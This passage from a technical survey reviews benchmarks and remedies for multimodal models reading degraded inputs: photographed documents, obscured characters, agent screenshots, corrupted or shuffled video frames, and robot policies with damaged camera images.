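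Gemini 3 Pro does almost equally well in all five conditions, while PP-StructureV3 loses more than half of its score on tilted pages. PP-StructureV3 is a traditional pipeline that analyses the layout before reading the text, and Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to layout rules that fail at steep angles. *RT-DocLayout* (2026) supports this explanation. Its method outlines text regions more precisely than ordinary boxes do, and its advantage is greatest on warped and tilted pages.

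Cui and colleagues claim that small specialised models consistently beat much larger general ones, but only three of the 12 specialised models in their results beat Gemini 3 Pro, and two of those three come from their own team at Baidu. They also retook any photographs with unreadable text, so the scores don't cover the illegible photographs that people sometimes take of their own documents.

Results also vary between sets of real captures. Xiaomi reports in the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) that its model scores 95.2 on Real5-OmniDocBench but 87.9 on Wild-OmniDocBench, a similar benchmark of recaptured pages introduced in *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026). A score on real photographs therefore depends a good deal on who took them and how.

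Models tested on both DocPTBench and Real5-OmniDocBench allow a comparison of simulated and real captures. *DocPTBench* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares 981 original pages with 1,381 "photographed" ones. Only 400 of these are real photographs, showing 100 pages under four conditions each, and the other 981 are software simulations. The main measure is edit distance, roughly the share of characters someone would have to change to correct the output, averaged over text, formulas, tables and reading order. The table compares the increase in this error on English pages with the points lost on Real5-OmniDocBench when models read four kinds of phone photograph instead of scans.

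| Model | DocPTBench: increase in error | Real5: average loss | Real5: largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| dots.ocr | 21.2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| MinerU2.5 | 26.2 | 5.6 | 14.8 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 27.0 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 41.0 | 15.3 | 23.2 |

All five models lose less on the real photographs, and dots.ocr loses almost nothing. The two scores aren't equivalent, and a scan is a slightly worse starting point than a digital original, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap as large as dots.ocr's. R-Bench found the opposite, with lower scores on real corruption than on simulated corruption, so simulation can evidently be too harsh or too mild, depending on its settings. DocPTBench could help settle the question if it reported separate scores for its 400 real photographs and for simulations of the same 100 pages.

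OCR-Robust's losses are harder to compare with these because its questions need only part of the text on a page. Its blur and snow also leave the layout largely intact, whereas tilting and warping do the most damage to several of the models that parse real photographs. Cheng and colleagues say they did not set out to simulate real conditions.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *WildDoc*, tested question answering on real photographs of documents, taking four of each under different conditions. Models did much worse on these than on the usual scanned or digital documents, especially when the paper was wrinkled, bent or creased. The researchers recommend comparing models by consistency, the share of questions answered correctly in all four photographs, instead of by accuracy alone. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly in each set of photographs could have a consistency anywhere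 from 20% to 80%.

### Marking characters as unreadable

Page-parsing scores change very little in response to the errors that matter most in a bill or a prescription. On a page of 2,000 characters, one wrong digit changes the text score by 0.05 points. An invented digit also affects the scores about as much as a missing one, although a missing digit is easier to notice.

He and colleagues built KIE-HVQA to test for invented text. It has 400 questions about identity cards, receipts, invoices and similar documents, in which software has blurred or covered some of the characters. Each character belongs to one of three classes:

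- **Clear** characters must appear in the answer.
- **Partly obscured** characters that a person could still make out must also appear, but the model has to list them as unclear.
- **Unrecognisable** characters must appear as spaces.

In one example, the word is "Beautiful", with the "e" partly covered and the "t" and "i" completely covered. The correct answer is "Beau", two spaces and "ful". A model that answers "Beautiful" fails the test, because it could not have seen the missing letters. This rule makes more sense for an identity number than for a common word, which a person would complete automatically.

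The benchmark scores the clear characters, the unclear ones and the final text separately. In training, He and colleagues use the similarity

$$1 - \frac{d}{L},$$

where $d$ is the edit distance between the output and the correct answer and $L$ is the length of the longer one. If the model writes "Beautiful", two of nine characters are wrong, and it scores 78%. It scores the same if it leaves out the gap and writes "Beauful". The similarity of the final text therefore doesn't distinguish inventing letters from dropping them, and invention costs little when most of a word is legible. The separate score for unclear characters is meant to catch what this one misses.

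| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8% | 36.1% | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9% | 34.6% | 33.5% | 35.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 6.1% | 8.6% | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 49.7% | 57.3% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then reinforcement learning | 55.5% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 58.1% |

He and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples of reasoning about which characters are legible. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines similarity scores for clear characters, unclear characters and the final text. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. The untrained model's score is uncertain because the published rows for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models are identical, with an average of 21.5%. On ordinary text-reading tests, the trained model did about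 as well as the original.

The reward for unclear characters seems to matter. When the researchers rewarded only clear characters, the score for unclear ones was 44.2%, compared with 57.3% after fine-tuning alone and 61.3% with all three rewards.

The paper describes the 28-point lead over GPT-4o as a gain in "hallucination-free accuracy", but it is a difference between average similarity scores, which don't measure how often either model invented a character. GPT-4o's score of 22.8% on clear characters is also suspiciously low for a model that reads ordinary documents well, and InternVL3-78B does no better than the 8-billion-parameter version. These models may have failed to list the characters in the required format, in which case part of the improvement came from learning the format. Some of the training and test images also come from the same collection of receipts, so the results don't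 show whether the model would mark unreadable text in a photograph of a crumpled prescription.

### Screenshots for models that operate a computer

Some models operate a computer by looking at screenshots and deciding where to click or what to type. Screenshots have no shadows or camera shake, but the software may compress them or shrink them until button labels are only a few pixels tall. No published study appears to measure how this compression or shrinking affects a model's success at computer tasks.

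The closest evidence on degraded screenshots is limited. OCR-Robust includes 30 phone screenshots but doesn't score them separately, and its corruptions don't include compression or shrinking. Real5-OmniDocBench includes photographs of screens, but these have reflections and interference patterns that screenshots don't have. JPEG compression did little harm in VLM-RobustBench, but its questions were general and didn't test reading small interface text.

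Even rare misreadings could matter for an agent that works from screenshots, because a task can take many steps. With a 1% chance of misreading something important at each step, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of at least one such misreading. The agent can sometimes recover when the next screenshot shows an unexpected page, but not if it has already sent a payment to the wrong account. A useful test would run the same tasks at several screenshot sizes and compression levels, and count wrong clicks separately from misread text.

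### Remedies for documents

The simplest remedy for degraded text is a better picture, which is also the only reliable one when the text has become unrecognisable. A user can flatten the page, hold the phone parallel to it and move closer, and a developer can crop the image to the relevant part before the service shrinks it.

When a page image has only geometric distortion, software can correct much of it. Du and colleagues ran their photographed pages through a commercial unwarping service, which straightens tilted and curved pages. DeepSeek-OCR's error on English pages had risen from 13.4% to 54.4%, and unwarping lowered it to 22.1%, reversing 79% of the increase. Unwarping reversed 80% of the increase for PaddleOCR-VL. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error had risen little, and unwarping reduced it only from 18.2% to 16.9%. Blur and uneven lighting remain after unwarping and probably explain much of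 the remaining error.

Unwarping mostly moves existing pixels. Restoration that generates sharper strokes is riskier for text, because it may turn a smudged 3 into a crisp 8 and remove the only sign that the digit was uncertain. *DocIntent* (2026) proposes basing the restoration on the question and on whether the model can answer it from the image, and uses WildDoc's photographs as a test. The baseline prompt has the model answer with low, medium or high confidence but gives it no option to report that the text is unreadable.

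A separate text recogniser can also serve as a check on the model. Both systems read the same field, and a person looks at it if they disagree. In OCR-Robust's pipelines, by contrast, the language model never sees the image. Suppose the model misreads 5% of fields and the recogniser 10%, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong on 0.5% of fields, and the error goes unnoticed only if they produce the same wrong text. A person would have to check up to 15% of the fields.

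It is too optimistic to assume that the two systems make independent errors, since the same smudge can mislead both in the same way. The check probably works best if the recogniser relies little on a language model, because two language models may fill a gap with the same plausible word. None of the benchmarks above tests this arrangement. Some documents also contain information that helps detect misreadings. The items on a receipt should add up to the total, and many account numbers include check digits that expose most single-digit errors.

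## Video models under damaged frames and broken timing

A blurred photograph of a receipt may make the total unreadable, but in a video of the same receipt the next frame may be sharp. A video model benefits from this redundancy only if it receives enough frames, and most receive a small sample. Some faults, such as water on the lens, also damage every frame in the same place.

### From video to visual tokens

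A 60-second video at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 frames. Software selects some of them, usually at equal intervals, and resizes them. A vision encoder processes each selected frame much as it would a photograph, and the language model receives the resulting visual tokens in order, sometimes with a timestamp before each frame's tokens.

Video models differ widely in how many frames they receive. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models, each with its own sampling rule. From a 60-second video, InternVL3.5 would receive 32 frames, the Qwen models about 120 and VITA-1.5 only 16. At 256 tokens per frame, InternVL3.5's frames take up 8,192 tokens. The Qwen models had a budget of about 25 million pixels for the whole video, so a longer video leaves fewer pixels for each frame. A widescreen frame can be about 610 × 343 pixels in a one-minute video but only about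 250 × 140 in a six-minute one, which is too small for most text to be legible.

Many models also compress tokens over time. Several Qwen models merge each pair of consecutive frames, while other systems average similar tokens or drop patches that hardly change. Averaging a damaged frame with a clean one weakens the damage but spreads it to the tokens for both moments. Noise can also interfere with methods that drop unchanged patches, because it makes a still background appear to change.

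### What sparse sampling can miss

If software samples $n$ frames evenly from $T$ seconds, the frames are $T/n$ seconds apart. An event that lasts $d$ seconds, where $d$ is shorter than this spacing, falls between two samples with a probability of about

$$1 - \frac{d\,n}{T}.$$

If a model samples 8 evenly spaced frames from a 60-second video, the frames are 7.5 seconds apart, so a 5-second event has a $1 - 5/7.5 = 1/3$ chance of falling between them. If the model then loses two of the eight frames, the chance of catching the event falls from 2/3 to $2/3 \times 6/8 = 1/2$, because a 5-second event can contain at most one sampled frame.

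Dense sampling protects much better against scattered losses than against one long gap. With 32 frames, the spacing is about 1.9 seconds and the same event appears in two or three of them. Losing a quarter of the frames at random hides the event only about 3% of the time. If the eight lost frames are consecutive, the chance rises to about 20%.

*Towards Video Thinking Test* (2025) separates sampling errors from errors of understanding by using questions that can be answered from a manageable set of frames. Otherwise, a model might score low only because it never received the frame it needed.

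Extra frames don't automatically help. Averaging four frames with independent noise would halve the noise, but a language model won't necessarily combine them this way. *Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding* (2026) points out that video models typically treat all frames as equally reliable, so a damaged frame can count as much as a clean one.

### Damaged frames and damaged timing

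| Fault | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Noise, blur, heavy compression | damaged frames in the right order |
| Dropped frames | intact frames with a gap |
| Frozen or repeated frames | intact frames, some of them out of date |
| Shuffled frames | intact frames in the wrong order |
| Lost packets | damaged, frozen or missing frames |

Lost packets can damage both the frames of a video and their timing. To save space, most frames store only the changes from other frames, so an error persists until the next complete frame. If the file has a complete frame every two seconds, one lost packet can spoil up to two seconds of video. A model that samples two frames per second could receive four spoiled frames. A model that samples only eight frames, one every 7.5 seconds, would probably receive none, but a single spoiled frame would be an eighth of its input.

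Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2022) compared damaged frames with broken timing in *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, before video language models were common. They tested six networks that name the action in a short clip, using 90 perturbations, 25 of which affected timing. On Kinetics-400, a set of roughly ten-second clips, the R3D network kept 61% of its accuracy under noise and 97% under damaged timing.

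All the networks were robust to reversed, shuffled or frozen frames on three of the four datasets. The exception was SSv2, which shows people doing simple things with everyday objects, probably because recognizing these actions depends more on the order of the frames. One frame of a swimming pool is enough to suggest swimming, but opening a box looks like closing it when the video runs backwards.

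### Video language models on corrupted frames

GRAPE-Bench has 32,523 multiple-choice questions about videos of driving and daily life, each with a clean and a corrupted version of the video. It uses twelve corruptions at one strength each. The 23 models' overall scores fell by 7.8 to 11.4 percentage points. Glass occlusion, which covers parts of the picture with blurred, translucent patches, lowered the models' average score by 20.1 points. Defocus lowered it by 14.1 points, low-bitrate compression by 11.0, and errors in the video data by 4.4. The order could change with other settings, and different corruptions were also applied to different videos.

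Accuracy often fell most on simple questions. Glass occlusion lowered it by 27.1 points on the easiest level and by 14.0 on the hardest, although He and colleagues note that accuracy on hard questions starts lower and so has less room to fall.

As a rough check on whether more frames help, the table shows the drop in points for the six models with 27 to 38 billion parameters.

| Model | Frames | Motion blur | Bit errors | Wet lens | Glass occlusion |
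|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2 per second, up to 768 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 8.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 2 per second, up to 768 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 2 per second, up to 768 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 10.4 | 16.4 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 32B | 2 per second, up to 768 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 12.2 | 19.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32 | 7.1 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 15.5 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 32 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 20.6 |

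The four densely sampled models lose less performance to motion blur, which can vary from frame to frame as the camera shakes. They have no consistent advantage with a wet lens, where the drops stay in place throughout the video. This is consistent with extra frames helping only when the damage changes. But the models also differ in training and frame size, and there is no clear pattern for bit errors, even though they too change over time.

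GRAPE-Bench also includes 572 real driving videos, most of them from rain, snow, fog or night. Gemma 4 31B beats Cosmos-Reason2 32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points on the synthetic versions of these conditions but trails it by 5.2 to 7.4 points on the real footage. The scenes and questions also differ between the two sets, and the real videos have no clean counterparts, so this reversal doesn't show that simulated weather is a misleading test of robustness. Cosmos-Reason2 may just be better at answering questions about this kind of driving footage.

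Commercial models were tested only on the real-footage test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86.4%, slightly ahead of the best open model, Kimi K3, at 85.4%. All three received at most 32 images per video, shrunk to 768 pixels on the longer side.

*INFACT* (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 16 frames per video. Their accuracy on the original material correlated at 0.98 with their reliability under visual degradation, misleading evidence and disrupted timing. Models with similar accuracy on the original material still differed under particular disturbances, so direct tests are still needed.

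The timing of the damage may also matter. *Value-Guided Iterative Refinement and the DIQ-H Benchmark for Evaluating VLM Robustness* (2025) corrupts a video stream early, late or intermittently while the model answers a series of questions. Early damage tests whether the model recovers once the picture clears, and late damage tests whether it retains information from before the damage. An average over the whole video would not distinguish recovery from retention.

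### "Modality Fault Lines"

In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that take text, pictures and sound together. Of their 273 questions, 196 come with video and 77 with a still image. They damaged the text, the pictures, the sound or a combination, but removed none of them.

At the highest strength, noise in the pictures lowered accuracy by an average of 11.4 points, motion blur by 2.4 and defocus by 1.2 (calculated from the published scores). Removing the pictures lowered it by 12.6 points, so noise removed about 90% of the accuracy the pictures added, and defocus about 10%. Defocus did far more harm in GRAPE-Bench, perhaps because that benchmark used a stronger blur or because its models had no soundtrack to use.

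On questions whose original answer still held, the most harmful picture corruption lowered the models' scores by 11.0 points and people's by 2.2, so most of the models' loss was avoidable.

When text and pictures were damaged together, Kang and colleagues found an average loss of 6.3 points on videos from Social-IQ, 6.8 on videos from VALOR and 6.3 on still images from OmniBench. Having several frames gave no visible protection, although the questions also differ between the sources. The paper doesn't report results for each picture corruption separately for video.

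Damage to timing appears to matter less. Scores fell by 2.8 points in a group of tests that shuffled or reversed the frames, removed the middle ones, or shuffled the audio. Changing the number of frames (from one to 16, plus the default setting) made a difference of 3.1 points. If one frame is nearly enough to answer these questions, the small loss from shuffling is weak evidence of robustness to bad timing.

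Two other timing results are larger. Moving the key frame to the start, middle or end made a difference of 9.8 points. Putting sound and picture out of sync by up to eight seconds gave a figure of 11.0, but the paper labels this as the slope of a curve, so it may not be comparable with the other drops.

### Why shuffled frames sometimes cost little

*Video-Index* (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B 32 frames in random order. Across 51 benchmarks, the median score was 96% of the same model's accuracy with the full video. *What Happens When* (2025) found that two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks.

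Shuffling a video's frames can remove the only evidence for an answer. If only the frame order shows whether someone opened or closed a box, no model can answer reliably after shuffling unless it can restore the order, for example from timestamps or a clock in the picture. A high score on shuffled frames counts as robustness only if the model can do this. Otherwise, the questions probably didn't depend on order.

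Two differences help separate the explanations. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) defines them as

$$\text{multi-frame gain} = \text{acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{acc}_{\text{one frame}}, \qquad \text{order gain} = \text{acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{acc}_{\text{shuffled}}.$$

Three hypothetical benchmarks show how to read them:

| Full video | One frame | Shuffled | Multi-frame gain | Order gain | Likely explanation |
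|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 69% | 2 | 1 | one frame is usually enough |
| 70% | 45% | 68% | 25 | 2 | several frames matter, in any order |
| 70% | 45% | 47% | 25 | 23 | the order matters |

The second pattern seems more common than the first. In *Video-Index*, a single frame came close to the reference score on only 8 of 78 benchmarks, while written captions of 32 separate frames did so on 23. Many questions evidently require finding the right moment in the video, but not understanding what came before or after it. A continuous clip one tenth the length of the video preserved a median of 78% of the accuracy.

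*Lost in Time* (2024) found that some questions in MVBench, a widely used video test, need only one frame, including questions from tasks meant to measure understanding of time. On questions that did require understanding of time, shuffling the frames caused a large drop in performance for a model called Tarsier.

Models can also use common sense to make up for missing frame order. *What Happens When* suggests that they infer the usual course of events from isolated frames. For example, a model that sees a raw egg and a fried one can guess which came first. Reversing the frames is a useful control, because a model that relies on common sense will still describe the usual order.

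A model can recover the true order of shuffled frames if each frame keeps its original timestamp. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* therefore removes, reverses or mismatches the timestamps separately from the frames. It also changes the position codes that mark each token's place in the language model's input sequence.

*TimeBlind* (2026) uses questions that leave no such shortcuts. GPT-5 scored close to chance with one random frame (52.2%), shuffled frames (49.6%) and no video (47.3%). The score on shuffled frames is not by itself a sign of weakness, because the shuffled input no longer contains the answer.

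*Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) dropped or shuffled frames with a probability of 0.2 in 200 MVBench videos. Scores did not fall for Gemini 1.5 models, rose 3.2% for ShareGPT4Video-8B, and fell more for Claude models than for most others. The paper credits some small models with being more robust to bad timing, but a 3.2% change on 200 videos is only about six answers. It also suggests that Claude models may have lost more because they relied more on precise timing, which would be a strength on normal video.

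Shuffling is also unlikely in practice, where faults more often drop or freeze frames and leave the rest in order. *MVTamperBench* (2024) comes closer to these faults, testing 45 models on videos with parts dropped, masked, repeated, rotated or replaced. Some models with over 70 billion parameters did badly, while a few with under 7 billion were good at detecting the tampering. But detecting a gap doesn't show that a model can answer correctly despite it. Researchers could test this by dropping or freezing frames in videos with order-dependent questions like TimeBlind's, and keeping only the cases in which the remaining frames still show the answer.

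## Robot policies with degraded camera input

A robot's wrong movement, unlike a wrong answer about a video, changes what the cameras record next, so one misread frame can affect the rest of the task.

### From camera image to motor command

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs motor commands. Roboticists call it a policy, their term for anything that chooses a robot's actions. Developers usually build one from a pretrained multimodal language model. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common designs. OpenVLA combines two vision encoders, a projector and a 7-billion-parameter language model. It divides the range of each movement into 256 intervals and predicts an interval as it would predict a word. Pi-0 adds a smaller network that outputs continuous movements.

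The policy takes the current images, the instruction and often the positions of the robot's joints, predicts a short sequence of actions, carries out the first few, then repeats the process with new images. In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026), the robot arm makes 30 movements a second. Its policy predicts 50 actions and executes 25 before using new images, so a prediction made from a bad frame controls the arm for about 0.8 seconds.

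### How small errors compound

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and each step independently succeeds with a probability of 0.99. The whole task then succeeds with a probability of

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

At a success rate of 0.97 per step, the whole task succeeds with a probability of only 0.22. A loss of two percentage points per step, which would look minor on a question-answering benchmark, thus cuts the task's success rate by almost two thirds.

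A smear on the lens affects every step of a run, so real errors tend to cluster in the same runs rather than occur independently. With an average 1% chance of a fatal error at each of 50 steps, the task would succeed 99% of the time if all the errors fell in the same runs, but only 50% of the time if no run had more than one. Some errors are harmless because the next image shows that the gripper is slightly off and the policy corrects it.

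Other errors make the next one more likely. Policies learn mainly by imitating successful demonstrations. If blur causes the gripper to close beside a cup and knock it over, the next image shows a fallen cup and an empty, closed gripper, which hardly ever appear in those demonstrations. The policy may then choose badly even if the camera is working again. Suppose it makes an error in 1% of familiar situations and never recovers. It will spend an average of

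$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right) \approx 11$$

of the 50 steps off course, compared with half a step if it always recovered at once.

Two experiments support this account. Fei and colleagues changed the robot arm's starting position without damaging the images, and pi-0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. Lee and colleagues corrupted the images partway through long simulated tasks. The success rate of SmolVLA, a small open policy, fell from 71.5% to 43.9% when the corruption persisted. When the corruption cleared after 64 actions, the rate was 57.2%, so about half of the loss remained even with clear images.

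### Damaged images and changed scenes

Most of this research uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks, such as putting groceries in a basket. Its test tasks are nearly identical to its training tasks, and many policies succeed more than 90% of the time. Two harder versions appeared in 2025.

LIBERO-Plus makes seven kinds of change, but only one, "sensor noise", damages the image itself. Despite its name, it consists of artificial fog and four kinds of blur, with no random pixel noise or dirt on the lens. The others change the camera's viewpoint, the lighting, the background, the objects, the robot's starting position or the wording of the instruction. The table shows success rates from Fei and colleagues for the visual changes. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that predicts several actions at once.

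| Policy | Original | Blur and fog | Viewpoint | Lighting | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 19.3% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 76.7% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 51.4% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 72.3% |
| pi-0 | 94.2% | 79.4% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| pi-0-FAST | 85.5% | 75.8% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 70.3% |
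| UniVLA | 95.2% | 25.3% | 4.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 34.3% |

An overall robustness score would hide which image changes each policy can handle. Pi-0 handles blur and fog about as well as OpenVLA-OFT, but it rarely works when the viewpoint changes. UniVLA handles new backgrounds but fails on most blurred or foggy images.

Newer policies have higher total scores on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its policy, 2.1 points more than pi-0.5, the successor to pi-0. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a policy that had no extra training for the benchmark and scores 96.8% on the original LIBERO. But only 1,601 of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus tasks involve damaged images, so a high total score is weak evidence that a policy can handle blur.

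*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, pi-0 and pi-0.5 after changing the objects' appearance or position, the instruction, the task or the surroundings, with 50 runs per task. It did not corrupt the images. Success rates above 90% fell to near zero under some changes, mainly those to position and task. OpenVLA and pi-0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place. When the researchers removed the object, the policy still reached for the object's usual spot.

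In corruption tests on LIBERO, a policy that repeats a memorised movement could look robust to blur because the objects are where they were during training. It needs only enough of the image to recognise the scene, and a blurred image may provide that. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera image, success fell to nearly zero. The policies therefore need their cameras, but the result doesn't show how much detail they need.

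The same researchers also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, including sensor corruption. Success was consistently lower than predicted by multiplying the separate effects of the two changes. Blur may therefore reduce success more in an unfamiliar scene than tests of blur alone suggest.

Studies also label image corruptions differently. *RobustVLA* (2025) groups motion blur with rotated and shifted images as "camera error", although rotation and shift leave the image sharp. Its motion blur spreads each pixel equally in all directions, which is closer to the blur from an out-of-focus camera.

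*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests more of the faults that a robot's camera might have. The table gives success rates at three severities.

| Policy | Fault | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | splashes on the lens | 52.0% | 38.5% | 26.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | occlusion | 41.5% | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | shadow | 67.5% | 66.0% | 65.0% |
| TBD-VLA | camera shake | 67.0% | 70.5% | 42.0% |
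| TBD-VLA | defocus blur | 69.0% | 69.5% | 55.5% |
| TBD-VLA | compression | 64.5% | 67.5% | 65.0% |

The small rises between low and mid severity are probably due to chance. The scores are consistent with 200 runs per setting, and with that many runs, a score between 65% and 70% would have a standard error of just over three points. Splashes and occlusion hide part of the scene, and both lower scores sharply even at low severity. Compression makes little difference, as in VLM-RobustBench.

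### OpenVLA and pi-0.5 on ImageNet-C corruptions

*StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied 18 or 19 corruption types from an ImageNet-C software library to LIBERO. The figures below are averages of the paper's published success rates over the four task sets.

| Policy | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 86% | 59% |
| pi-0.5 | 97% | 87% | 63% |
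| VLA-Adapter | 96% | 77% | 40% |
| StableVLA | 97% | 89% | 67% |

Success rates fall most on long tasks, as one would expect if errors compound. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate falls from 93% with clean images to 72% at severity 5 on the spatial tasks, and from 94% to 40% on the long ones.

StableVLA is a modified version of VLA-Adapter, a small policy with half a billion parameters, so the last two rows show the effect of a defence. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the projector, discussed earlier as a possible source of error in multimodal models. They added a second path beside it that compares the feature channels and suppresses those that vary independently of the rest, as random noise tends to do. They kept the original path because a robot needs fine detail to grasp things accurately. Neither policy was trained on corrupted images, yet StableVLA's success rate at severity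 5 was 67%, compared with 40% for VLA-Adapter. However, the researchers adjusted the balance between the two paths for different task sets, which a developer can't do for an unknown task.

### More than one camera

Many robots have a fixed camera that shows the workspace and another on the wrist, close to the gripper. In the LIBERO-Plus results, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds on 76.7% of tasks with blur or fog, compared with 51.4% for a version trained without the wrist camera. But the benchmark corrupts only the fixed camera's image, as Lee and colleagues point out. The higher score therefore mostly shows that a clean wrist image can make up for a corrupted fixed-camera image.

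Lee and colleagues therefore tested SmolVLA both ways:

| Corruption at severity 5 | Fixed camera only | Both cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 43.0% | 25.0% |
| Zoom blur | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| Glass blur | 65.5% | 56.5% |
| Fog | 52.5% | 46.0% |
| Average | 54.0% | 43.9% |

With clean images, the same policy succeeds 71.5% of the time, so a clean wrist image prevents a little over a third of the average loss. In practice, this protection applies to a dirty lens, which normally affects one camera, but not to real fog or poor light, which affect both.

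When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the fixed camera, three policies still succeeded 43.0% to 67.3% of the time. A wrist camera alone is evidently enough for many of these tasks if the policy has learned to use it.

### Restoring the image first

A restoration program can clean each image before the policy receives it, so the policy needs no retraining. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) trained such a program on pairs of clean and damaged frames. They tested it on LIBERO's long tasks and on Meta-World, another simulated benchmark. Each cell gives the success rate without and with restoration.

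| Damage | pi-0.5, LIBERO | SmolVLA, LIBERO | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% → 89% | 43% → 33% | 58% → 47% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% → 89% | 16% → 11% | 33% → 41% |
| Gaussian noise | 87% → 79% | 13% → 4% | 28% → 35% |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62% → 89% | 1% → 15% | 20% → 41% |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2% → 87% | 0% → 3% | 21% → 32% |
| Water drops | 68% → 87% | 11% → 15% | 40% → 43% |

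The gains from restoration for pi-0.5 are impressive, especially with heavy lines. But restoration reduces success in five of the 18 before-and-after comparisons, not counting a one-point change for pi-0.5 on clean images. The paper lists pi-0.5's result with Gaussian noise as a recovery, although restoration lowered success by eight points. The paper gives no trial counts, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

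The test also favours restoration because the program learned from successful runs of the same tasks, with the same five kinds of damage. When a black square hides the objects in the middle of the image, the program must fill them in from the surroundings and what it learned about the scene. If someone had moved a bowl hidden by the square, the program might draw it in its usual place, and the robot would reach for it there. Neither Meta-World nor LIBERO's standard tasks were used to test for this error.

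Running restoration only when an image looks damaged could avoid its drawbacks on clean images. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tried this with the X-VLA policy on 300 cases in which noise and occlusion appear during the task. The restoration program runs if the estimated noise reaches 12 on the 0–255 brightness scale or if something seems to cover at least 3.5% of the image. Restoration raised success in these cases and changed it only slightly overall in the versions without the mid-task fault. The added noise had a strength of 24 or 36, far above the threshold, so milder damage would be a harder test of detection.

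### Training on corrupted images and adapting during a task

Corrupted training data for robots is easy to make because blurring the images in a recorded demonstration doesn't change the scene, so the recorded movements are still correct. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with altered images, viewpoints, lighting and other conditions. The model's success rate on blurred and foggy images rose from 78.6% to 89.3%.

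The training and test images had the same types of corruption at different strengths, so the result is weak evidence of how the policy would handle unfamiliar types. The study also lacked a comparison policy given the same amount of extra training on clean images. Because the new runs repeated the movements of successful demonstrations, they didn't teach the policy how to recover after a mistake.

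Lee and colleagues instead adapt the policy while it runs, using the actions that it planned but didn't execute. In simulation, SmolVLA plans 50 actions and carries out eight. If the image then suddenly becomes blurred, the remaining 42 still come from a plan based on a clear image. Across 1,000 such moments, they compared this old plan and a new plan based on the blurred image with what the policy would have planned from a clear current image. The old plan's median distance from that clear-image plan was 0.64, about half the new plan's 1.29.

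Their method, SALT, has four steps:

1. Compare the current visual tokens with the previous ones, and start adapting if they change more than they normally do on clean images.
2. Adjust a small set of the policy's weights so that its prediction from the damaged image moves closer to the leftover plan.
3. Make a new plan with the adjusted policy and execute its first actions.
4. Use the rest of that plan as the target for the next adjustment.

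Average success under the five corruptions rose from 43.9% to 53.2% for SmolVLA and from 58.7% to 66.0% for GR00T N1.7, a policy from Nvidia. Success on clean images changed by at most one point. However, the method needs a good plan to start from. When the corruption was present from the beginning, as it would be with a lens that was already dirty, SmolVLA's success rate rose only from 32.5% to 32.9%.

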